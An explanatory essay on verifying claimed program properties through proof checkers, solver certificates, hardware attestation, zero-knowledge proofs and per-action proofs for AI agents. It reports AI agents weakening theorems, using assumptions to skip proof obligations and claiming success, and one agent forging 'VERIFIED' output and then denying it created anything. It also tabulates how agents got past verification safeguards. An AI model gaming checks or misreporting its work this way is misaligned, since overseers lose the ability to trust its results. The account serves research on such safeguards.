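Lean's developers encourage people to attack its checkers, and anyone can submit a checker to their public site, the Lean Kernel Arena. In their June 2026 slides, they argue that disagreement between independent checkers exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. De Moura's account supports this, because the developers of nanoda and Lean had each fixed a fault that the other program didn't have. Each discovery can also become a permanent test. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* tests 19 entries for the July fault, and 15 of them reject the false proof. The proof kernel from Lean 4.28.0 accepts it.

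This is a strong argument for Lean as a long-term tool. A mathematician can recheck an old theorem with next year's version and withdraw it if the proof fails. But a buyer who needs an answer now is exposed to any faults that haven't been found yet, and may have no way to undo the deal after paying the seller.

Open testing also depends on people reporting what they find. A researcher gains a reputation by publishing a proof of False, but a deceiver in a large enough deal gains more by keeping it secret. In the discussion that Hanson started, Vadim Fomin said his marketplace for proofs used play money because he wasn't confident that it was robust. Deceivers also have partial access to the models that helped find the faults, since Hulin and Trail of Bits used versions of GPT-5.6.

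If no one found another accepted false proof for a long time, that would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that a checker never accepts one, because that is a claim about every input. Kang and Kim prove that an automatic search for attacks that stops after a limited number of attempts will miss infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the model that generates the attacks.

A rough calculation shows how much a second checker might help. Suppose half of all sellers deceive, every honest seller can supply a proof, and a deceiver has an even chance of knowing a way past Lean's proof kernel. Of the five faults in the table, one also defeated a current nanoda, and two defeated a version from before its July fix. Five reported faults are a tiny sample, but if the same proportions applied to a deceiver's secret ones, the buyer's position would be:

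| Checkers used | Chance that a deceiver gets through | Probability that a seller with an accepted proof is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's proof kernel | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Lean's proof kernel and an outdated nanoda | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Lean's proof kernel and a current nanoda | 0.1 | 0.91 |

If the seller demands 60, the buyer needs a probability of 0.43, so any of these checks is enough. If the seller demands 90, the buyer needs 0.86, and only the last combination is enough. If the seller demands 99, the buyer needs nearly 0.99, which none of them provides. Larger sums also make the first figure worse, because a deceiver who stands to gain millions will search harder for a fault than one who stands to gain 30.

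The buyer can improve these odds by choosing the checkers after the seller has handed over the proof. Kumar's file worked against particular versions of two programs, and a seller who doesn't know which of the Arena's checkers the buyer will use has to defeat many of them at once. In the Arena's test of the July fault, most checkers took well under a second. Some are less mature and may reject valid proofs, so the buyer has to decide in advance which rejections should end the deal.

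The buyer can also insist on a simpler proof. Several of the faults involved elaborate features of Lean that a proof about a four-line program doesn't need. For the price-60 program, the seller could reasonably write the proof in a smaller logic with a verified checker such as Candle. For a commitment that lasts months, the two sides can put the payment in escrow and run the proof through newer checkers before releasing the money.

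## Checking the answers of automatic solvers

A buyer who asks for a simpler proof may learn that the seller has no formal proof, because many program verifiers never produce one. They turn the program and its specification into logical formulas and pass these to an automatic solver, such as Z3, which Sewell and colleagues used on seL4's binary. If the solver reports that no counterexample exists, the verifier accepts the program.

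Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, works this way. Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2023), in *Verus*, explain that the programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants beside the code. Verus combines them into verification conditions, much as Necula and Lee's generator did for packet filters, and sends these to Z3. For a price program that adds a surcharge to its minimum, the main query might be:

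```
surcharge ≥ 0
minimum = 60 + surcharge
answer = REJECT if price < minimum, otherwise ACCEPT
price < 60
answer = ACCEPT
```

The first three lines describe the program, and the last two describe a violation of the specification. If no values make all five lines true, the program can't accept a price below 60. Real queries are much longer. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short loop whose query has about 6,000 lines, because Verus adds axioms about vectors and other standard constructs.

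### An answer with nothing to inspect

When such values exist, the solver can return "satisfiable" and list them. For the fake program with the checksum exception, it might list a price of 30 and a history with the right checksum, and the buyer could run the program on them to confirm the violation. If the solver runs out of time, Verus doesn't accept the program either.

When a solver answers "unsatisfiable", it gives no example that the buyer can check, so the buyer has to trust the solver. Shah and colleagues count 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, the other main solver for this work. Both can produce proofs of their answers, but program verifiers don't check them, partly because producing them slows the solver. On queries from the Dafny verifier, Z3 solved 98.0 per cent within a minute without proofs and 66.5 per cent with them.

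The buyer also has to trust the translation from program to query. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) studied hax, which translates Rust into the language of another verifier, and wrote five pieces of insecure cryptographic code to exploit gaps in the tool. All five compiled and passed their tests, and hax translated them without a warning. In some cases the translated program behaved differently from the Rust original, so a property correctly proved of the translation could be false of the original.

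A seller can also get Verus to accept a program without exploiting any bug, because Verus lets programmers assume facts. After the line "assume(false)", Verus accepts every later claim in the function. Another instruction makes Verus accept a function's specification without examining the function. Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* describes these mechanisms, which honest programmers need when they verify only part of a system. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an AI agent that used an assumption to bypass the proof obligations it could not meet, and then reported success.

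### A certificate for four clauses

A solver can justify "unsatisfiable" with a certificate. Solvers reduce much of their work to clauses, lists of alternatives of which at least one must be true. Philipp gives an example with two variables, x and y, that can each be true or false:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Every combination of values breaks one of these clauses. Here the buyer could try all four combinations, but with 100 variables there would be about 10^30. The certificate instead adds two clauses, each with a hint that lists which earlier clauses to use and in what order:

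5. x (hint: 1, 2). Suppose x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which breaks clause 2. So x must be true.
6. The empty clause (hint: 5, 3, 4). Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and this breaks clause 4.

The empty clause has no alternatives, so nothing can satisfy it. Deriving it shows that the original four clauses contradict one another.

The solver had to discover that x was worth deriving and which clauses to derive it from. The checker only goes through the listed clauses in order, confirming that each one forces a value, until the values make the last clause false. Without hints, the checker might have to search millions of clauses for the next useful one. As with Necula and Rahul's oracles, a wrong hint can only make a correct checker reject the certificate.

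Queries about programs also need arithmetic. In the surcharge query, the contradiction comes from three inequalities:

price < 60, 0 ≤ surcharge, 60 + surcharge ≤ price.

For a step like this, the certificate contains a multiplier for each inequality, here 1, and the checker adds the multiplied inequalities. Both sides of the sum are price + surcharge + 60, so a number would have to be less than itself.

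### Checkers written by AI agents

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, November 2026) describes a system that counts a solver's answer only if a verified checker accepts its certificate. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, including the checkers and an extension that makes Z3 write certificates. A person reviewed only the specifications, such as the statement that a formula is unsatisfiable whenever the checker accepts a certificate for it.

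An agent that can't prove a theorem may weaken it, as agents did while working on CertiCoq and CompCert. Philipp's system therefore freezes each specification after review, and software blocks changes by the agents that have to meet it. The agents then built two checkers for almost every certificate format. Isabelle generated one from definitions the agents had proved correct. The agents wrote the other, faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus.

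Each result comes with a trust manifest, a list of what its user must still trust. The manifest includes every assumption in a proof and every unverified component, with a reason for each. Another tool searches the code for assumptions and fails if they don't match the manifest.

Verus used Z3, the solver that the system was designed not to trust, to verify the Rust checkers. Philipp removed this dependence by collecting the queries Z3 had answered during that verification and having the finished checkers certify them. A validator recomputes each query from Verus's intermediate code and compares it with the one Z3 received. Four of six reviews found faults in the validator or the definitions it relied on, although it had reported full success each time. In one case, two components read a specially written symbol differently, and the system certified a false proof.

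The final version certified all 3,726 queries from 20 crates (Rust packages). Seventeen of the crates were small examples from Philipp's own work, and the other three were the checkers. Philipp acknowledges that this does not show how much of other people's Verus code the system could handle.

Certifying the queries took about 1,345 seconds, compared with 1,405 for Verus's own run, but for one crate Verus took 75 seconds and certification took 545. Checking a finished proof is quicker than searching for one, but checking these certificates is not always quicker than solving the queries again. The buyer therefore gains independence from Z3 but does not reliably save time. The seller's hardest work is writing the invariants and hints, which are already in the source code.

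The agents also built checkers for clingo, an answer-set programming solver that takes problems described as sets of rules. Clingo can report that a problem has no solution or that no solution is better than the one it found. Of 15,693 runs that produced a certificate or should have, both checkers accepted 15,662.

For certificates like the one about x and y, the verified Rust checker was as fast as the best unverified one on a single processor thread, and took 38 per cent as long on eight threads. It was about eight times faster than cake_lpr, an earlier verified checker, but cake_lpr's proof covers its machine code, whereas the Rust checker relies on the ordinary Rust compiler. All the timings come from one laptop that was also doing other work.

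### Six leaks around the checkers

Philipp next tested whether someone could get the system to approve a false claim. The first plan was to instruct AI agents to deceive it, but they refused or stopped partway. The agent that coordinated the project then wrote a fixed list of attacks. The checkers rejected all five false certificates, and the validator rejected all 39 attacks on the translation. The ordinary software and procedures around them failed in six places:

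| Safeguard | What got past it |
|---|---|
| Ban on editing frozen specifications | Common shell commands that changed the file |
| Search for hidden assumptions | An assumption in a file with an unexpected extension |
| Search for skipped verification | An instruction to skip it, split across two lines |
| Test suites | Tests that were empty, skipped or bound to pass |
| Validation of the translation | Any change, since no rule required the validator to run |
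| Verified reporting of results | Altered printing code that displayed "VERIFIED" for a rejected proof |

One of the deceptive agents had made the change to the printing code before it stopped. Its report stated that it had created nothing.

Philipp closed the six gaps, and every attack on the list failed in a second run, but a new variant might still succeed. The safeguards also run under the same user account as the agents, so a determined agent could disable them. A seller has even more control over their own computer, so the buyer should run the checkers elsewhere.

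### False answers and a proof of the wrong problem

While testing the system, Philipp found soundness faults in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One checker, lrat-check, accepted an empty clause with no hints, so it would "refute" clauses 1 and 3 of the example on their own, although both hold whenever y is true. Another, drat-trim, treated numbers with a leading zero as base 8. It read "−010" as −8 and therefore found a contradiction between the clauses "variable 8 is true" and "variable 10 is false". The third, lrat-trim, let a clause of the form "x or not x" force a value.

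Z3's fault involved finite sets. Suppose B is a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0, and the union of B with itself has four members. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these conditions, but Z3 returned "unsatisfiable". Clasp, the solver inside clingo, reported that a problem with two solutions had none. Boolector and Bitwuzla confused variables that shared a name. Philipp's certified queries don't contain the formulas that trigger these faults.

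The fifth solver was Sundance, which Shah and colleagues designed for program verification. It has only 13,612 lines and writes a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer, but it ignored commands that withdraw an assumption. Philipp gave it a script that assumed x = 1, withdrew that assumption, and then assumed x = 2. Sundance kept both assumptions and proved that they contradict each other. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof because it was valid, though for a different problem from the one in the script. A deceptive seller could do this on purpose, so the buyer must generate the queries from the program, as Necula and Lee's kernel did, and check the certificates against those queries.

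### What the seller might send

If the seller of the price-60 program sends only the message "verified", the buyer learns nothing, since every deceiver can send it too.

A log of solver answers is only slightly better. The seller can type "unsatisfiable" beside any query, or list true answers to queries about another program. A buyer with the source code can run Verus to produce the real queries and answers, and so doesn't need the log. This buyer should first search the source for assumptions, and still has to trust Z3's answers.

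Certificates let the buyer stop trusting Z3, but not the earlier stages of Verus that read the Rust program. Philipp knows of three faults in those stages, in the version the system uses, that each let an ordinary program pass with a false postcondition and no declared assumption. Z3 correctly answers the faulty query it receives, so the certificate is valid and the validator accepts it. Philipp's own checkers are partly protected, because every certificate must also pass a checker that doesn't depend on Verus. The price-60 program has no such second check. However, two of the faults require an unusual recursive type and the third requires a special proof command. A program this simple needs neither, so the buyer can forbid both.

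| The seller sends | What the buyer can do | What the buyer must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| "Verified" | Nothing | The seller |
| A log and the source | Run Verus again | Verus, Z3 and the Rust compiler |
| Certificates and the source | Generate the queries and check the certificates | Verus's early stages, the certificate checker and the Rust compiler |

### What remains trusted

By Philipp's count, users of the system must trust about 14,900 lines of code, roughly 3 per cent of the size of Z3. The specifications and their Rust copies account for about 5,100 of these lines. The rest reads files, prints results or enforces the rules on agents. The count excludes Isabelle, the compilers, and Verus with its standard library.

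Philipp concedes that the system can freeze a wrong specification as easily as a right one. Human review often misses such errors. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit 161 programming tasks with human-written specifications. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80, and the tasks' creators accepted every finding. A specification can also omit something important. In the earlier project that Philipp described, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of encryption keys. The program passed every proof obligation because none covered that calculation, and the mistake became apparent only when the program failed to communicate with other software.

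A deceiver can deliberately exploit what a specification omits. The specification of Philipp's clause checker requires only that the certificates the checker accepts are correct, so a checker that also secretly sends its input to someone else still meets the specification. A price-60 program could secretly send out the buyer's messages in the same way unless the buyer's specification forbids it.

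*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* is a report by one author, Philipp, who notes that anyone can recheck the finished proofs and certificates, but that the account of how the agents behaved covers a single project. Nearly all the agents, including the reviewers, used the same model, so they may have overlooked the same errors. The manifests lack signatures, and no outside party has tied them to particular binaries, so a seller could send the buyer an accurate manifest for the honest program along with the fake program's binary.

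## Showing that the proved program is the one running

Even an honest manifest or a flawless proof leaves the seller free to prove one program and run another. To rely on the price-60 commitment, the buyer needs evidence for three separate claims:

- The seller's binary is the one the proof covers.
- The machine that answers offers is running that binary now.
- Nobody and nothing else can sell the good on the seller's behalf. This is exclusivity.

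### Matching the binary to the proof

A 32-byte hash can identify a binary of any size. If the theorem contains the bytes of the program, as Baek's theorems about Ethereum contracts do, the buyer hashes those bytes and compares the result with the hash of the seller's binary.

If the proof is about source code, the buyer must also connect the source to the binary. Compiling the same source twice often produces two different files, because build tools record dates, folder names or the order in which the computer listed the files. A reproducible build removes these differences, so everyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets the same bytes. The buyer can then build the program with CompCert and compare hashes. Two matching builds don't show that the compiler can be trusted, since a compiler infected with Thompson's back door inserts it every time.

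The hash must also cover everything that affects the answers. If the program reads its minimum price from a separate settings file, the seller can lower it from 60 to 30 without changing the program's hash.

### Asking the hardware what it has loaded

The buyer can't hash a file on a distant machine, and a dishonest seller would simply report the honest program's hash. Remote attestation gives this job to hardware. Some processors and cloud services provide a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's other software can't read or change. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe how attestation works. In the bargain, it could go like this:

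1. As the program loads into the protected area, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
2. The buyer sends an offer of 30 and a random number chosen for this offer.
3. The program answers REJECT and requests an attestation. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurement and a hash of the offer, the random number and the answer.
4. The buyer checks the signature using the chip maker's or cloud provider's published certificate. The buyer then compares the measurement with the expected hash and recomputes the hash of the exchange.

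The random number prevents the seller from reusing an old attestation. Without it, the seller could run the honest program on Monday, collect a signed REJECT for an offer of 30, and present it on Tuesday while running the fake one.

The hardware measures the program only when it loads. If a later message overwrites the minimum price, as the fault in Lean's runtime would have allowed, the measurement still matches the honest program. The buyer therefore needs both the attestation, which identifies the program, and the proof, which covers what it does after loading.

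The buyer also has to trust the chip maker, the firmware (the built-in software that helps measure and isolate programs) and the machine's physical security. In 2025, several research groups published attacks on Intel's and AMD's protected areas that used inexpensive equipment connected to the computer's memory. Some recovered attestation keys, which let anyone who has them sign a document containing the honest program's measurement while running a different program. Outsiders rarely have the physical access these attacks require, but sellers have it to their own computers. The buyer can insist that the program run in a cloud provider's data centre, but then has to trust the provider not to help the seller.

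### The Proof-of-Guardrail experiment

A guardrail is software that checks an AI agent's inputs, actions or responses and blocks those that break a rule. People who use an agent on someone else's machine can't see whether its developer runs the advertised guardrail. Jin and colleagues used attestation to let users check this while keeping the developer's agent private.

They put the guardrail and OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, into a protected area on Amazon's cloud service. The measurement covered a complete software image, including a small Linux kernel, Python and other supporting software. It didn't cover the developer's private instructions to the agent, which were added later as secret data. The agent could reach a language model only through a server inside the protected area that applied the guardrail. The language model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the protected area, as did the model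 that judged whether content was safe. A user can check which outside services the program calls, but has to decide whether to trust them.

To test the user's check, Jin and colleagues tampered with the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the agent's response 100 times. The check detected every attempt.

Responses and guardrail checks took 25 to 38 per cent longer than on an ordinary machine. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one, mainly because the whole image has to fit in memory. At less than $5 a day, it still costs little compared with most proofs.

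Jin and colleagues also built a version for the messaging service Telegram, in which the agent requests attestations itself. In this version, the signed hash covers the response but not the user's message, so it doesn't show which message the agent was answering. A seller using such a system could try to push the price up by presenting a genuine REJECT of another buyer's offer of 20 as the answer to an offer of 65.

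Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof of guardrail as proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe content in their test. Because the guardrail's code has to be public, a malicious developer can also test attacks on a copy until one gets past it. If the measured software has a fault, the developer's unmeasured agent might run commands inside the protected area and bypass the guardrail.

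The price-60 program doesn't share the accuracy problem, because its proof covers every price and history. But nobody has proved that the Linux kernel and the other software in an image like this one are correct. The buyer should ask for an image that contains as little as possible besides the proved program.

### Proving an answer without trusting the machine

The buyer can avoid relying on special hardware if the seller proves that a particular program returns a given answer for a particular offer, because it then doesn't matter which machine did the calculation. Cryptographers have developed succinct proofs, which are short and quick to check even when the calculation was long. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

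In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that AI agents attach such proofs to important actions. The method turns a rule into a polynomial that equals 0 when the rule holds and is positive when it doesn't. "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², "A and B" becomes the sum of their polynomials, and "A or B" becomes their product.

The price rule is "the price is at least 60, or the answer is REJECT". Let u be 0 if the price is at least 60 and 1 otherwise, and let a be 0 for REJECT and 1 for ACCEPT. The rule becomes u × a² = 0. Accepting a price of 70 gives 0 × 1 = 0 and rejecting a price of 30 gives 1 × 0 = 0, so both are allowed. Accepting a price of 30 gives 1 × 1 = 1, which violates the rule.

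For longer calculations, the prover records each step in a table, along with a pointer to the earlier step it depends on. To show that 2² = 4, the prover records 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, and the rule requires each result after the first to be twice the one it points to. A correct answer without these steps fails the check.

Proof systems use polynomials because they let one random test replace a check of every step. In a typical system, a false record produces a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere, and such a polynomial of degree d is zero at no more than d points. The prover must fix the polynomial before learning which of p possible points the test will use, so a false record passes with a probability of at most d/p. If d is a million and p is about 10^76, that limit is about 1 in 10^70.

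A certificate in Gabbay's design contains the proof and names the policy, the action and the approved settings of the proof system. The receiving system rejects any action whose proof fails. Gabbay gives no proving times, and acknowledges that a certificate doesn't show whether the policy was well chosen or whether the software that translated it into polynomials has bugs.

A buyer who knows the minimum is 60 can see whether an answer breaks the rule without a certificate. Certificates are more useful when the rule involves a secret. For example, a seller could fix a secret minimum in advance and prove that each rejected offer was below it.

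### Proving a property of hidden code

A seller may also want to keep the whole program secret, since it could reveal how far the seller would go in later rounds. The seller can publish a cryptographic commitment, which hides the program but prevents the seller from substituting another one later. The seller can make one by hashing the program together with a secret random number. If the hash left out the random number, a buyer who knew everything in the program except the minimum could hash the program with each minimum from 1 to 100 and see which hash matched.

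*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that a hidden system meets a public specification. One example is a program that tries to open a network connection and must not wait forever. The prover publishes a ranking function, which gives each state of the system a number. The number may never rise and must fall each time the system spends another step waiting. Since it can't fall below 0, the waiting must end. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the hidden program's steps obey these conditions.

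Berrang and colleagues' more general method examines every state separately. It took about half an hour to list the states and transitions of a system with some 3,600 states, and ran out of memory on one with about 6,200. Their other method requires that a program's conditions and updates use only linear arithmetic, as those of a price program with a surcharge do. They used it to verify a model of how a computer obtains a network address. The model has about two million states. Proving took 25 minutes on a machine with 32 virtual processors, and checking took 3 minutes. They caution that the specification or the ranking function may reveal the secret, in the extreme case because only one program fits them.

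Another approach is to run an ordinary proof checker inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which produces a proof that a program ran correctly on secret input. An earlier Stanford project, zkPi, handled part of Lean's language with a specially designed checker. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran nearly all of nanoda, the independent Lean checker, in a zkVM called SP1 for their MIT course project, *microLean and macroLean*. The resulting proof shows that someone has a valid Lean proof of a theorem, without revealing that proof.

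| Theorem | Ordinary Lean check | Making the zero-knowledge proof | Checking the zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not not not A" implies "not A" | 1.2 milliseconds | 909 seconds | 0.29 seconds |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | 2.3 milliseconds | 1,144 seconds | 0.27 seconds |
| n + m = m + n | 2.6 milliseconds | 957 seconds | 0.28 seconds |

Each zero-knowledge proof was about 4 kilobytes. Most of the 15 to 19 minutes went into a final step that provides the secrecy and takes the same time however long the Lean proof is. Without that step, generating a proof took between 12 seconds and 2 minutes. The buyer saves no time, because checking the Lean proof directly was at least 100 times faster. *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, describes a comparable virtual machine for the solver proofs that program verifiers rely on.

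The system built by Wang, Li and colleagues publishes the theorem, which would normally contain the seller's program. Hiding the program too would require a theorem stating that some program matches the published commitment and rejects every price below 60.

Hiding the Lean proof also prevents the buyer from running it through checkers the seller didn't expect. A buyer who has only the zero-knowledge proof learns that one version of nanoda accepted something, and nanoda had soundness bugs in 2026. To use another checker, the buyer has to ask the seller for a new zero-knowledge proof.

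### A forged proof about a hidden circuit

In March 2026, Google's quantum computing group used a zkVM to support a claim about a quantum circuit without publishing the circuit's design. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) states that the group has a circuit, identified by its hash, that performs a key step in breaking a common form of encryption. The circuit needs at most 1,175 logical qubits and 17 million operations, and it gave correct results on 9,024 pseudo-random inputs. The zkVM proved that a checking program had tested the hidden circuit and counted its operations.

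Two weeks later, Trail of Bits produced a proof that claimed an even better circuit, though no such circuit existed, and Google's original verification code accepted it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the checking program had skipped some checks on its secret input to save time, so a malformed circuit could make it perform resource-intensive operations without counting them. The zkVM had correctly proved what the checking program did. Google fixed the program, and the flaw did not affect Google's scientific claims.

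A buyer who accepts a zero-knowledge proof must therefore examine the checking program at least as carefully as an ordinary proof checker, because the evidence that would expose a trick is hidden. The buyer must also see what the program checks. A checking program that ran a seller's hidden code on 9,024 random histories would have about one chance in 476,000 of triggering the checksum exception.

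The zkVM can be faulty too. LambdaClass' *The future of ZK is in RISC-V zkVMs* describes a bug in SP1 that let a malicious user prove false statements. Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports further flaws, which SP1's developers fixed before making them public. Formal proofs may reduce this risk. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes Lean libraries that define such cryptographic systems precisely, so that engineers can verify real code against them.

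### Why exclusivity remains open

Even perfect evidence about the program doesn't cover what the seller does elsewhere. An attestation describes one protected area on one machine, and a zero-knowledge proof describes one calculation or one hidden program. The binary can be the proved one, the hardware sound, and each answer freshly attested, and the seller can still have a clerk who accepts 30 by telephone. In Jin and colleagues' system, the developer usually controls the channel between the user and the agent, and can send other messages outside it.

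The buyer should offer 30 if more than 4/7 of such sellers have a clerk, however good the proof and the attestation are. The calculation is the same as for a fake program.

Gabbay's certificates work when the receiver wants protection from forbidden actions, because the receiver can refuse any action that lacks a certificate. The Airlock in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, which requires a proof for every action, also controls only the actions that pass through it. In the bargain, the forbidden action is a sale at 30, which the buyer would gladly accept. The buyer has no reason to refuse it for lacking a certificate, so someone else has to ensure that the clerk's acceptance has no effect.

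One way is to take the power to sell away from the seller. The program could create a signing key inside the protected area and use it only for sales at 60 or more. This helps if whoever hands over the good, such as a warehouse or a land registry, will act only on that signature. The buyer then has to trust the warehouse or registry, and needs assurance that the seller can't give it new instructions. A contract on Ethereum can do the same for a digital token by holding the token.

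Even then, the seller could take 60 through the official channel and promise to refund 30 by bank transfer. The program would have met its specification, although the buyer paid only 30. But the buyer would have to pay the full 60 first and trust the seller to send the refund, even though the seller is offering to break another promise.

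## Proof-Carrying Contracts: a proof for every action

A seller might negotiate through a large language model instead of a four-line program. Nobody knows how to prove what such a model will answer to every possible message, so this seller can't supply a proof that the model rejects every price below 60. In October 2026, Ciliberto and colleagues proposed leaving the agent unverified and requiring a proof before each of its actions. The agent runs inside an Airlock, a program that holds whatever the agreement protects, such as money or a passport. The agent can act on the outside world only by sending the Airlock a request and a proof that the action keeps to the agreement. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise, it only returns an error message.

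The proposal covers two situations. People may want to restrict their own assistant, which can make mistakes or obey instructions hidden in an email. They may also hire another company's agent, which they can't inspect and which could favour that company's products.

### What the agent has to prove

A contract describes the relevant facts in a state, for example how much the agent has spent and which hotels it has booked. It also contains:

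- Clauses, which every state must satisfy while the contract is active. C(s) means that state s satisfies them.
- Tools, which are the actions the agent may request. Each has a tool model, which defines the states the action could lead to.
- A view, which is the part of the state that the agent can see.
- A control step, which the Airlock runs by itself between the agent's actions.
- A test of whether the contract is still active.

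In the model, D(i, s, s′) means that using a tool with input i in state s could lead to state s′ at any moment during the action. If the agent has spent 500 euros and asks to book a room for 900, the model must include a state with 500 euros spent, since the booking may fail, and one with 1,400. It must also include outside changes during the action, such as a cancellation by another hotel. A model that includes impossible states is still safe to use, but it makes proofs harder to find.

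The statement that the agent must prove is called the obligation. For input i and view v, it is:

For every active state s where View(s) = v and C(s) holds, at least one s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C(s′).

The agent sees only the view, so its proof has to cover every state that would produce the same view. If the view shows only that spending so far is between 1,000 and 1,100 euros, and the budget is 2,000, the agent can prove that a 900-euro booking is safe but can't prove that a 950-euro booking is.

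Requiring at least one s′ prevents the agent from exploiting situations that a tool model excludes. A model can exclude situations in which the tool shouldn't run, such as paying the agent before it has finished the job. The model contains no next state for those situations, so "every next state satisfies the clauses" is true simply because there are none. Without the requirement, the agent could use this to collect its fee at once.

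Like Necula and Lee's kernel, the Airlock itself determines what the proof must establish. Gabbay's certificates also accompany individual actions, but they establish that an action meets a stated rule. A proof for the Airlock must cover everything the tool model allows to happen during the action.

### A trip for 2,000 euros

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. Every hotel it books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. A language model with a fixed prompt produces the ratings. Both sides choose this setup when they sign and agree to treat the model's answers as correct.

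The family also deposits the agency's 300-euro fee in escrow with the Airlock, separate from the travel budget. The agency receives the fee when its agent proves that it has confirmed bookings for all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock returns the fee to the family.

Ciliberto and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to cheat:

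| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, for 260 euros | Rejected, because the hotel has no rating |
| Rate Hotel Belvedere | 5 |
| Rate Hotel Belvedere again | 5, from the record |
| Rate Hotel Aurora | 8 |
| Book Hotel Aurora for 900 euros | Accepted |
| Send the passport to an address from an email | Rejected, because only the consulate may receive it |
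| Collect the fee | Rejected, because the visa is still pending |
| Collect the fee after the visa arrives | The agency receives 300 euros |

When the agent tries to book the Belvedere, the tool model includes a state in which the booking has succeeded. That state violates the clause about ratings, so the obligation is false and has no valid proof. For the Aurora, either the booking fails and spending stays at 0, or it succeeds and spending rises to 900 for a hotel rated 8. Both outcomes satisfy the clauses, and Lean can check such a short list of cases automatically.

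The Airlock doesn't have to detect the commission or classify the email as an attack. It also protects the agency, because the family can't withhold the 300 euros once the agent has proved the job is done. The session is an illustration with simplified proofs, not a record of a test.

### The Airlock's loop

Before a contract starts, the Airlock checks a certificate with the evidence for the contract's assumptions. It then runs the control step once, which starts the contract only if everything is ready, including the escrow. After that, it repeats four steps:

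1. Publish the current view with a number.
2. If the agent has sent a request, start checking its proof in a separate process.
3. If the checker has accepted the proof and the request hasn't expired, carry out the action. Each accepted request allows only one action.
4. If the contract is still active, run the control step.

The facts may change while the agent looks for a proof. Each request therefore specifies the view it relies on and the number of control steps, n, that may pass before the action. The proof must show that the action is safe after any number of control steps up to n. If the agent relies on view 40 and chooses n = 10, the request expires after view 50. A larger n gives the agent more time, but the proof must then allow for more changes. A request also becomes invalid if the agent has carried out another action since the view it relies on.

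The control step can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. Suppose an agent may spend 100 euros on computing, its jobs cost 2 euros a minute, and stopping them takes 5 minutes. The Airlock must begin stopping them before the bill passes 90 euros, because they will cost another 10 euros before they stop. If the control step waits a minute at a time, it can keep waiting only while the bill is at most 88 euros.

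### A cap of 600 euros a night

Many safeguards for AI agents use a fixed rule to decide which actions to allow. For the family's trip, a cap of 600 euros a night would limit spending to 1,800, within the 2,000 budget. But the cap rejects a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, although the total is 1,900. The Airlock would accept all three bookings, because the agent can prove that the running totals of 900, 1,400 and 1,900 are within the budget.

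Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe rule using the same tool models, view and time limit can allow an action whose obligation is false. Requiring the obligation to be true is therefore as permissive as a safe rule can be under those conditions.

The example makes fixed rules look worse than they are. A better rule, allowing any booking that keeps the total within 2,000 euros, would accept all three nights without any proofs. The proposal acknowledges that a fixed rule can match the obligation when a program can always decide whether the obligation holds and somebody has worked the rule out in advance. Proofs are more useful when such a rule is hard to find. For a self-driving car, it is easy to define a crash but hard to list every situation in which braking would cause one.

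### Why the clauses always hold

The main theorem, Theorem 1, states that once a contract starts, every state satisfies its clauses until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. It assumes sound checking, coverage, correct initialization and control, and execution integrity, which the next part explains. The proof is by induction on the Airlock's operations:

1. The control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses.
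2. Suppose an operation begins in such a state. If it is a control step, the certificate guarantees that every state it can reach also satisfies the clauses.
3. If it is an action by the agent, the checker has accepted a proof, so the obligation is true. The obligation covers the actual starting state, because at most n control steps have passed since the agent's view. The tool model includes every state that the action can reach, so all of those states satisfy the clauses.
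4. The next operation begins where this one ended, so the same argument applies again.

No step of the proof depends on the agent's intentions, so the theorem also holds for a malicious agent. Ciliberto and colleagues have published a Lean version of their definitions and proofs.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will achieve anything. An agent that never sends a valid proof books no hotels, and the clauses still hold. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock will at least have begun to close the contract by then.

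### Seven assumptions and who could break them

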